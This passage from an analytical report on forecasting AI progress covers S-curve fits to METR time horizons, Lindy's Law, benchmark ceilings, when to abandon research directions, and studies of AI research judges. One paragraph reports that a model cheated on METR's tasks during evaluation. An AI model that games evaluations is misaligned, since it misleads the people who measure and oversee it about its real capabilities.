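$d$ is the release date, $b$ is the quality of base models and $r$ is the quality of their training in long reasoning. Both $b$ and $r$ are S-curves, with weights set by $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and $r$ counts only for models that reason. Base models improved first, as companies added data and computing power. When that progress slowed, better reasoning training kept the total rising.

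Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about the product of $k$ S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

Here $x$ is time, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ is the spacing. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Before the first inflection point, all $k$ technologies grow exponentially, so the product grows as $e^{kx}$. Each technology then stops contributing to this growth as it passes its inflection point, and the product levels off after the last one.

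With three technologies spaced four units apart, the growth rate falls from about 3 at the start to 2, then 1, then almost 0. Successive technologies keep the total rising until the last one flattens, but the line bends steadily downwards on a logarithmic chart because the doubling time gets longer at every stage. METR's doubling time, by contrast, got shorter.

The theorem has this property because it assumes that every technology has been improving exponentially from the beginning, including those nobody has invented yet. The equation Ge and colleagues fitted to the data doesn't make that assumption. Its reasoning term contributes nothing until reasoning models exist, so their arrival can speed growth up. This is closer to what happened, but it also means a third technology could speed growth up again.

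The fitted inflection points were November 21, 2024 for base models and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The second date is a projection from at most seven reasoning models, the last released more than six months before the predicted bend. METR warns that small changes in the data can give "wildly different asymptotes" when a logistic curve is fitted to only its left side, as in the top row of the ceiling table above.

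The plateau is partly an assumption, because the total must flatten if the model contains two technologies and both follow S-curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave it to specialists to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. That judgement depends on knowledge of the research and can't be made from a list of release dates and horizons.

### Expecting a trend to last as long again

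Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten replied in May 2026 that the next model released after the analysis had exceeded the fitted S-curve. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20, eleven days after the date on the preprint. Its horizon is about 12 hours, three times the curve's implied ceiling, and the lower bound of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is also above that ceiling.

Alexander compares this failure with two older ones. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. The World Energy Outlook repeatedly forecast a slowdown in the growth of solar power that didn't happen. These cases show that experts can predict a bend too early many times in a row, but not how often such predictions are wrong, because Alexander picked notable failures. He also notes that people who extrapolate trends too far are equally easy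 to mock.

Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, for trends that nobody understands. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives it another seven years, and puts the chance that it will end within two years at 22%.

The figure follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. Let $a$ be the trend's age, $T$ its total length and $u = a/T$ the fraction that has passed, with every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The trend lasts at least $f$ more years if $T \geq a + f$, which is the same as $u \leq a/(a + f)$. The chance of that is $a/(a + f)$, so

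$$P(\text{ends within } f \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{a}{a + f} = 1 - \frac{7}{9} \approx 22\%$$

The chance reaches 50% when $f = a$, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also says to expect seven years "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last an extremely long time. The formula belongs to a family called Pareto distributions, in which the chance of lasting another $f$ years is $\left(\frac{a}{a+f}\right)^n$. For the average to be seven more years, $n$ must be 2, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is then $1 - (7/9)^2$, or about 40%.

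The estimate also depends on the starting date. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative, which lowers the chance of the trend ending within two years to 18%. If the trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was only about 20 months old in May 2026, and the chance was about 55%. The rule does not determine which of these trends to use.

The moment of observation is also not really random. People start to ask whether a trend will end when it is famous, unusually fast or showing signs of trouble, and any of these could change the odds. Alexander himself questions the Pareto assumption and asks what it would mean for AI.

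The rule's 22% is the probability of any change in the trend's shape, including an acceleration like the one in METR's trend after 2023. The chance of flattening within two years should therefore be lower than whatever figure the rule gives.

Alexander offers the rule as a fallback for people with no model of the process, and says it is better to understand the process. His example is an epidemic, but Castro and colleagues' results suggest that even a good epidemic model may not identify the turning point in advance. Forecasters know much less about what drives AI progress, so an explicit model of it should also give a wide range of dates.

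A model can still be useful if it includes a cause that people can track. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold a year before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand as quickly as it did from a small base. This forecast doesn't require the curve to have started bending.

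### What later measurements showed

Metavert lists METR's estimates for the leading models released between November 2025 and April 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
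| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

The single S-curve clearly failed. METR has enlarged its task set since Ge and colleagues took their data, so the comparison isn't perfect, but that change would have to make a very large difference for a four-hour ceiling to hold.

The product model took longer to test because its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon gives roughly seven hours on that date. Reasoning would then have been just past its midpoint, so the model's ceiling should be around 15 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November update that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working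 week is about 40 hours, so the predicted plateau has not appeared.

METR's original exponential was too low as well. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to only about 10 hours by November 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar error. In January, before she joined METR, Cotra predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

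The exponential did better than the S-curve, but a faster exponential fits events since February better than the one in the original dispute does. Those events are weak evidence about Alexander's 22% estimate, because his two-year period runs until May 2028 and a single outcome can't confirm a probability.

Over the same period, METR was running out of tasks long enough to challenge the models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its earlier suite take a person 16 hours or more, and METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When almost no tasks are long enough to make a model fail, the estimate depends on a handful of results. A shortage of hard questions flattens an ordinary test score, but here it mainly widens the confidence interval.

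With intervals this wide, a bend could go unnoticed for months. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is five times its central estimate. An S-curve does not fall to a fifth of the exponential it first followed until it reaches 80% of its ceiling, two doubling times after the inflection point. At 129 days per doubling, that is more than eight months, and a single measurement this uncertain would not clearly contradict the exponential before then.

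Cheating makes the longest measurements even less certain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Progress after Mythos Preview would have seemed to stop under the first count and to accelerate sharply under the last.

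*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated evaluations, which use much longer tasks, on November 20. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The working-week estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more believable with the longer tasks than it would have been with the old suite.

The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR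 used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a distortion in the time-horizon scale that could also affect the growth rate. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easy range during 2024, so part of that year's acceleration may come from this distortion.

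The scale can't explain the growth since then. From o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours a year later, horizons doubled a little more than three times, all above the easy range. If the trend follows a single S-curve, the early formula gives a rough lower limit for its ceiling. A curve at 20% of its ceiling takes 25% longer to double than it did at first, and METR's doubling time shows no such increase. Any ceiling is therefore probably at least five times the current level, although growth from a new technology could be hiding the slowdown of an older one.

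METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that software can check, so progress on other kinds of work may follow a different curve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two harder tests in the November update, in which models had to design new AI evaluations or score philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models' scoring was worse than people's.

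Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google contradict METR-based forecasts. Naam extrapolates a best horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

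Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which converts scores on Epoch AI's capability index into time horizons. METR's own 80% estimate for Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours in April and, doubling every 129 days, would have reached about 7 hours by September. That is still around 34 times OpenAI's figure. The internal data give good reason to doubt that METR's horizons describe everyday research work, but a few months of data can't show whether progress on that work has passed an inflection point.

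### Fitted ceilings on ordinary benchmarks

Most benchmarks have a known maximum score, which should make the ceiling easier to find. Krakauer fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the frontier scores on five language-model benchmarks, using data up to December 2025. A Gompertz curve is an S-curve with its inflection point 37% of the way from floor to ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve.

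Krakauer chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, but a difference of less than about 2 gives little reason to prefer one model over another.

| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Ceiling of the best S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
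| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | straight line chosen |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | straight line chosen |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

On MMLU and GSM8K, the three shapes fit about equally well, so the data can't show whether there is a bend. This is unsurprising, since each S-curve has four parameters and MMLU has only seven points. The straight lines for GSM8K and MATH would pass 100% if extended far enough.

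A Gompertz curve fitted to HumanEval scores gives a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible and which no later score can test. Krakauer interprets it as a sign that the benchmark had not yet saturated. A forecaster could avoid this result by fixing the ceiling at 100%, but that would ignore the errors in the answer key that often keep the real ceiling lower.

GPQA Diamond is the one case with strong evidence of a bend, because both S-curves fit far better than a straight line. Its fitted ceiling of 92% was barely above the 91.9% that Google had reported for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models in the data. By the end of 2025, two models that were not in Krakauer's data had scored above that ceiling, with Google reporting 93.8% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and OpenAI reporting 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

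The fitted ceiling was therefore slightly too low. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gap between 92% and 93.8% is about four answers, which could be luck. The estimate was this close because the scores used for the fit already covered nearly the whole curve.

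## Evidence a judge could use to place a direction on its curve

Curve fitting usually finds a ceiling only once the scores have almost reached it. A learned judge that has to give advice earlier needs other evidence, such as how many experiments fail, how many resources each gain takes and what the remaining errors look like. All of these signals can mislead, so the judge would have to combine several.

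### Ceilings and recent gains

The most direct evidence is the distance to a ceiling estimated without using the curve, for example by checking a sample of a test's answer key. This distance can help place a direction on its curve when recent gains alone can't. In the earlier worked example, the second and seventh years brought equal gains, but 66 points remained below the known ceiling of 95% after the second year and fewer than 4 after the seventh.

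Progress can be slow even when a score is far below its ceiling, because a power law can approach the ceiling extremely slowly. The methods may also have a lower ceiling than the test does. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendations. One part sorts books into groups, and its main score measures how similar the books in a group are, with a maximum of 1. Agents that could use only the books' content scored at most 0.633. After people also gave them data on customers' behaviour, they reached 0.735.

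The size of recent gains shows the current slope, but only if the judge looks back over a suitable number of experiments. The other Amazon system recommends six books at a time, and its score is how often they include the customer's next purchase. Chandran and colleagues set an alarm to go off when the best score had risen by less than 8% in relative terms over the last five experiments. With a window of three experiments, noise set the alarm off too often, and with a window of eight, the agent had already wasted a lot of computing power by the time it went off.

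Small recent gains can also occur because the searcher is stuck. When the alarm went off at a score of 5.48%, a second AI agent reviewed the history and told the first to change the input data instead of the model. The score rose to 5.98% within three experiments and later to 6.90%. There was no control run without the advice, so some of the gain might have happened anyway.

### Which experiments help, and what they cost

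The share of experiments that improve results takes failures into account, so it uses more of the record than the progress curve does. But some failures have nothing to do with the direction. In one Amazon run, eleven experiments in a row failed because the scoring program timed out. The share also depends on how ambitious the experiments are. An agent that only adjusts settings may get many tiny improvements in a nearly exhausted direction.

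Cost per gain matters because experiments can differ in price. One experiment on the six-book system cost about 760 times as much as one on the grouping system. Progress can also slow while gains stay the same size, as when three successive one-point gains take 10, 20 and 40 experiments.

This signal misleads when the benefits of spending come later. Chandran and colleagues added an agent that repaired code before each expensive run. On its first use, it fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have left seven of eight processors idle for more than ten hours. A judge that counted the whole cost of building this agent against the next gain would conclude that returns were getting worse, even though the experiments were becoming more reliable.

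### Other teams, re-tests and leftover errors

If independent teams using the same family of methods all level off at about the same score, that score is probably close to the methods' ceiling. If they level off at different scores, at least the lower-scoring teams stopped short of what the methods can reach, as did most of Cai and colleagues' eight identical agents. Agreement is weaker evidence when teams share software, training data or assumptions. Many teams working on document retrieval made little progress in the decade before BERT.

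Re-tests show whether recent gains were real. This matters more as a direction slows, because real gains shrink while chances for a lucky result keep accumulating. For example, Amazon's score of 6.90% was the best from 11 evaluation dates. The same model averaged 6.18%, which is 1.63 times the hand-tuned system's score rather than 1.82 times. Picking the best of 11 dates would typically add about 0.4 percentage points even if the dates differed only by chance.

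A gain should also hold at a larger scale. Chandran and colleagues re-tested the grouping system's design choices on a larger dataset, and its best score barely changed (0.691 before, 0.692 after). But a judge should not treat every small-scale failure as final, because some ideas, such as mixup in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, help only later.

The remaining errors can suggest why a curve has flattened. Faulty labels suggest that scores are nearing the test's ceiling, while a large group of similar errors may be a target for a new method. An overall score can hide large differences in where methods fail. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), an AI agent tried to improve how a global vegetation model predicts burned area. Its two best candidates had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference well within the noise, but the higher-scoring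 one lowered the score for northern forests by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other.

The agent could use data on dryness, rainfall, temperature and vegetation, but not on lightning, wind or fires started by people. Srinivasan and Paragiri suggest that these missing causes may explain why it found no clean improvement. If so, the direction was close to its limit with those inputs, and new data could raise the limit. This kind of analysis depends on how people group the errors, and someone who tries enough groupings will find a pattern by chance.

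### Updating after five failures

Suppose that 40% of experiments help in a live direction, meaning one with plenty left to gain, and 8% help in a depleted one. These rates are close to the shares of changes that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept after it got access to research papers (38%) and on ImageNet (11%). If the direction is equally likely to be live or depleted at the start, the chance that it is live after $n$ failures in a row is

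$$P(\text{live}) = \frac{0.60^n}{0.60^n + 0.92^n}$$

| Failures in a row | Chance that the direction is live (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 39 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 |

Five failures cut the chance that the direction is live to roughly one in ten. A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, because it is five times as likely in a live direction as in a depleted one. One success after the five failures would raise the chance to 37%.

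The formula assumes that each failure is independent evidence. If all five experiments tried different settings of one bad idea, they count as little more than a single failure, and the chance is still close to 39%. Crashes should not count at all. A judge that counted Amazon's eleven timeouts would put the chance below 1%, even though those experiments tested nothing.

A more serious problem is that the direction may be live while the searcher is stuck. Suppose that all three explanations start out equally likely, that a stuck searcher also succeeds 8% of the time, and that a new searcher in a live direction would succeed 40% of the time.

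| Evidence | Live, searcher not stuck (%) | Live, searcher stuck (%) | Depleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Five failures | 6 | 47 | 47 |
| Five failures, then five more by a new searcher | 1 | 10 | 88 |
| Five failures, then a new searcher succeeds at once | 9 | 76 | 15 |

After the first five failures, the chance that the direction is live is now 53% instead of 11%. Only a different team or a fresh start can distinguish between the explanations in the last two columns, because both predict more failures by the same searcher equally well.

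The new searcher has to differ enough from the previous one, because a new copy of the same agent may return to the old approach. If a new copy of a stuck agent has a 50% chance of getting stuck in the same way, five more failures raise the chance that the direction is depleted to only 64%, not 88%.

### Learning-curve extrapolation

The closest working equivalent of such a judge is a method for predicting the learning curves of individual models, which plot performance against training time. Developers often train many versions of a model and want to stop the bad ones early, so they need to predict how each curve will continue.

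*Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer, called LC-PFN, to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. The training data was ten million artificial curves, generated by mixing three mathematical formulas for growth and adding noise. LC-PFN predicts a range of possible values with a probability for each. Training took about eight hours. Each prediction then took less than a tenth of a second, more than 10,000 times faster than an older statistical method.

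LC-PFN was trained only on artificial curves, but it matched or beat the older method in most comparisons on 20,000 real curves from 53 datasets, including images, text and protein sequences. Adriaensen and colleagues also used it to choose between models, stopping a training run when LC-PFN predicted at most a 5% chance that it would ever beat the best result so far. On 45 of the 53 datasets, this found good models 2 to 6 times as fast as training every model to the end.

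The speed-up was smaller on five datasets, and the rule failed on the other three. The curves for those three had an inflection point, and Adriaensen and colleagues think the rule probably failed because none of the artificial curves in the training data had a similar shape. They suggested adding curves with slow starts. The failure on these three datasets is the study's most important result for S-shaped research progress, because a predictor trained without slow starters is likely to mistake them for failures.

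*Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (Wistuba and Pedapati, 2020) found a similar weakness in an earlier method, which underestimated final performance when given only a short part of a curve. That method would have stopped every run after a few passes through the training data, so Wistuba and Pedapati did not let it stop any run before the 30th of 100 passes. Their own method also uses the network's design and curves from other datasets. On one image dataset, it cut a search from 1,021 hours of processor time to 11 and still found the best network.

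Newer methods learn from more varied or more relevant curves:

- *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) learns from real past curves, even incomplete ones. On a collection of small neural networks, it predicted more accurately than LC-PFN, especially when it had seen only a small part of each curve.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a predictor on 9,504 records of language models' accuracy on particular tasks. After seeing the first 20% of a training run, it predicted later accuracy to within 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a fitted logistic curve. It correctly predicted which of two models would finish ahead 76.6% of the time.
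- *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) trains on artificial curves that include sudden collapses and recoveries. It can pause a run and return to it later, which makes a wrong decision to stop less costly. On 86 image tasks, it did better overall than a rival that had trained on related tasks.

A forecaster who expects an S-shape can still predict later progress from early results. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), an S-shaped formula fitted to the first 30% of a model's training closely matched the remaining 70%.

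### What research histories lack

Three things that make learning curves predictable are missing from most records of research.

A laboratory can train thousands of small networks in a few weeks, but a field may have only a handful of research directions with long, detailed records. Artificial curves could make up for the shortage, as they did for LC-PFN, but someone would have to decide how common slow starts and sudden revivals should be, and the judge's advice would depend heavily on that choice.

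The record of a research direction also ends when researchers abandon it. Suppose 100 directions stop improving, researchers abandon 90 of them, and 4 of the remaining 10 start improving again. If every abandoned direction was depleted, the true revival rate is 4%, but if all of them would have recovered, it is 94%. The 40% rate among the ten that continued can't be assumed to hold for all 100, because researchers probably had reasons to continue with those ten. Benchmark collections of learning curves largely avoid this problem because their creators trained bad models to the end as well as good ones.

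Learning curves also share a horizontal axis, usually the number of passes through the training data, and each run has a planned end. Research records use months, papers, experiments or computing power, and nobody knows in advance how long a direction will last. LC-PFN's stopping rule depends on whether a run is expected to beat the best result before it ends. That test has no clear meaning for a research direction unless someone sets a budget.

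Long runs by AI agents could supply better records, because a laboratory can log every experiment and its cost, start several copies of a run from the same point, and require them to continue after a plateau. A judge trained on such runs might still mistake the tendencies of one language model for the limits of a research direction.

### When to leave a direction

Whether to continue a direction depends partly on what else the researchers could do, so even a perfect forecast of its next gain is not enough to decide. Biologists studied the same problem in foraging animals. A bird eating berries from a bush finds fewer and fewer, and at some point it should fly to another. In 1976, Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave, in a result called the marginal value theorem.

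Let $F(t)$ be the total gain after time $t$ in one place and $T$ the time it takes to move to the next. If all places are alike, the long-run rate of gain is

$$R(t) = \frac{F(t)}{T + t}$$

At the best leaving time $t^*$, the slope of $R$ is zero, which gives the condition that Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013) state in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*:

$$F'(t^*) = \frac{F(t^*)}{T + t^*}$$

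The left side is the marginal return from staying, and the right side is the average return from the whole cycle of moving and feeding. The animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat" (Charnov, quoted in Dunning 1988, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*).

At least while returns are falling, a laboratory should leave a research direction when the expected next gain per unit of resources drops below what the best alternative offers, counting the resources needed to switch.

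Suppose a direction yields $10\sqrt{t}$ points after $t$ months of productive work, and a team needs four months to learn a new subject and build its tools. The condition then gives $t^* = T$, so the team should do productive work for as long as switching takes, which is four months here. By then it has gained 20 points in eight months, counting the switch. That is an average of 2.5 points a month, and its current rate has fallen to the same level.

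Doubling the gains in every direction would not change when the team should leave, because it doubles both sides of the equation. But if only the alternatives improve, the team should leave sooner. Calcagno and colleagues prove this for places of different quality. The decision to leave a direction can therefore change without new evidence about that direction.

The best alternative may be a new searcher in the same direction. In the example with a possibly stuck searcher, after five failures the current searcher's next experiment has about a 10% chance of helping, compared with about 25% for a new searcher's. If the two cost the same, the laboratory should change the searcher before it gives up on the direction.

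### Why looking one step ahead fails

Under the marginal value theorem, the best time to leave a direction is when its returns have fallen to the average across directions. On an S-curve, returns also start below that average, so a judge that compares only the next gain with the alternative would leave at once.

Suppose the alternative to the S-curve in the earlier worked example is a direction that reliably gains 8 points a year, and switching to it takes no time or resources.

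| Years ahead from year 0 | Average gain per year on the S-curve (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 9.0 |

A judge that looks up to three years ahead would choose the steady direction. One that looks at least four years ahead would choose the S-curve, and the best plan is to stay for six years and then switch. The decision rule therefore has to consider the best average over any period ahead:

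$$\text{leave if} \quad \max_{h}\; \frac{\text{expected gain over the next } h \text{ units of effort}}{\text{cost of those } h \text{ units}} \;<\; \text{rate of the best alternative}$$

When each unit of effort returns less than the one before, the next unit is always the best one left, so this gives the same answer as looking one step ahead.

Computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between several options and learns an option's reward only by trying it. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) introduced a version in which an option's reward falls as the player uses it more. If the reward is the gain from one more experiment, such an option resembles a direction past its inflection point.

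In this case, the best strategy for a player who knows each option's next reward is always to take the largest. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) shows that this strategy can fail badly if some options lose value with use and others with time. Suppose direction A offers two months of work worth 10 points a month, whenever the team does it. Direction B offers 8 points a month, but only for the next two months, because the team will then lose access to a dataset. Over four months, a team that starts with A because its reward is larger gets 20 points, while a team that starts with B gets 36.

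Rising bandits are much harder because an option's reward grows the more often the player picks it. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) restates a proof that the best strategy is to pick the option with the highest total reward over the whole game and never switch. A player can't do this without knowing every curve in advance. The paper also proves that if rewards can rise in any pattern, every learning method will sometimes fall short of the best strategy by an amount proportional to the length of the game.

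Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, list choosing a research area among the problem's uses. In their example, one option gives no reward for the first half of the game and 1 per turn after that, while the others never give any. Until halfway, the good option looks exactly like the bad ones. Even if every option's reward grows by less and less, no method can guarantee more than $3/\sqrt{k}$ of the best option's total, where $k$ is the number of options, so the limit is 30% with 100 options.

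These are worst cases, and past curves can help a player do better. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, study rules that keep an option only while its payment is at least

$$m\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is roughly the best option's final payment, $t$ is the number of times the player has used the option, and $\tau$ is the length of the game. The exponent $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the player wait longer before giving up on an option. The player chooses $\alpha$ by testing which value would have worked best on past curves.

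This is close to what a learned judge would do, but the theory assumes diminishing returns from the start. Suppose the payment is total progress so far and the game lasts eight years. The S-curve in the worked example has made 3% of its final progress after one year, but even the most patient rule, with $\alpha = 1$, requires 12.5% by then and would drop it. An exponent of 1.7 would keep it, but if another direction stopped at 5% of the best one's final progress, the rule would take about sixteen months to drop it instead of about five.

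## How well models trained to judge research have done

A rule for when to leave a research direction needs a forecast of what further work would bring. Published tests mostly measure easier skills, such as predicting which of two ideas did better or choosing which experiment to run next. Models now beat human experts at some of these tasks, but the tests rarely measure whether a model can tell a direction in its early stages from one that is nearly finished.

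### Which of two ideas will win

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas, and it then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. At least one idea in each new pair appeared after June 2024, the cut-off for GPT-4.1's original training data, so the model could not have memorized the result.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than guessing. However, Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, so the untuned models may be a little better at this than their scores suggest.

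The trained judge did less well on harder material. On 45 difficult pairs from language processing, it got 29 right (64.4%), while majority votes of five experts got 22 (48.9%). Choosing the best expert on each topic in hindsight would have given 27. The judge scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, which researchers had carried out for another study. This score is probably the best guide to how it would do on a laboratory's own proposals, because nobody had selected these ideas for publication.

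*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on leaderboard results. The trained model picked the winning idea in 77.1% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. A version trained to give its reasons before choosing scored 71.35%.

The main test in that study is not really a forecast, because the judge trained on ideas from the same years as those it had to compare. The researchers grouped each leaderboard's ideas by year of publication and put about a fifth of each group in the test set. The judge could therefore have learned which families of methods had already become dominant. The dataset also leaves out pairs of ideas whose scores differ by less than 0.8 standard deviations. This removes many comparisons from directions where progress has flattened,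 because the top methods on a mature leaderboard tend to have similar scores.

Neither judge has to estimate where a direction is on its curve, because the training labels show only which idea scored higher. Wen and colleagues' judge might detect from related papers that a method is old and heavily studied, but its training rewards this only if it helps to predict the higher-scoring idea.

Other tests use experts' opinions in place of results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked researchers to compare AI safety research proposals written by Claude. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 77%. Their agreement was 53% before they discussed their disagreements. The 77% figure comes from after those discussions and counts only confident judgments with large score gaps. Nobody ran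 the proposed experiments, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals rebuilt from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Kanke summarises the models' results as a strong bias towards approval. A model with that bias would rarely give a laboratory reason to stop a line of research.

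### Choosing with earlier results in view

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested a judge inside a research agent on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one processor per attempt. The agent normally writes one new version of its program and runs it. With the judge, it writes 15 versions, the judge compares them in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The judge is an ordinary language model with no extra training, and it reads the new programs alongside those the agent has already tried and their scores.

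| Method | Final score | Hours to match the agent without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0.684 | 24 |
| Judge that only reads | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Judge that also runs small pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Running all 15 versions and keeping the best | 0.748 | – |

On this scale, 0 is the worst agent's result and 1 is the best published one. The last row is a limit for comparison, since it doesn't count the resources needed to run the 14 rejected versions. Judging with pilot experiments achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. But individual runs varied a lot. A run with either judge beat a run without one only about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals barely exclude 50%.

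Foster and colleagues also made a test from 1,000 pairs of programs in older runs. The correct choice is the program that led to the higher score, counting all later versions built on it. This label is closer to the value of a direction than most are, because it includes what a program makes possible later. Judges were more accurate when they saw more of the run's history. With five minutes of pilot experiments, the judge was right 78.5% of the time, and four hours raised this only to 84.0%.

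The labels are biased against programs that improve slowly at first, as those with S-shaped progress do. The older agents always built on their best program so far, so a program with a weak start got few chances to improve. It would count as a failure even if more work would have made it the best one.

The judge only chooses among new versions of a program that the agent has already decided to extend, so it also doesn't decide when to leave a line of work. Foster and colleagues left to future work the choice of which program to extend.

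### Whether better forecasts lead to better choices

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the size of a gain as well as the winner. They collected 2,653 records from nine research projects, such as training a small language model or making an existing one run faster. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each proposed change would help, with or without records of other experiments.

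Rank correlation measured how well the predicted order of the changes matched the true order, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation. In a separate test, the model chose three of 16 changes, and regret measured how much gain it lost by missing the best one.

| Source of the records | Rank correlation without records | Rank correlation with records | Reduction in regret (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
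| The same project | 0.51 | 0.77 | 58 |
| Other projects | 0.63 | 0.73 | 52 |

Better forecasts usually led to better choices, but not always, because a forecaster can put most of a list in the right order and still miss the best item. On the Marin project, records from elsewhere raised the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.50, yet regret rose slightly. On the project about running speed, Claude ranked the changes much better than a simple method that copies the results of similar past changes (0.88 against 0.62), but the simple method lost less from its choices.

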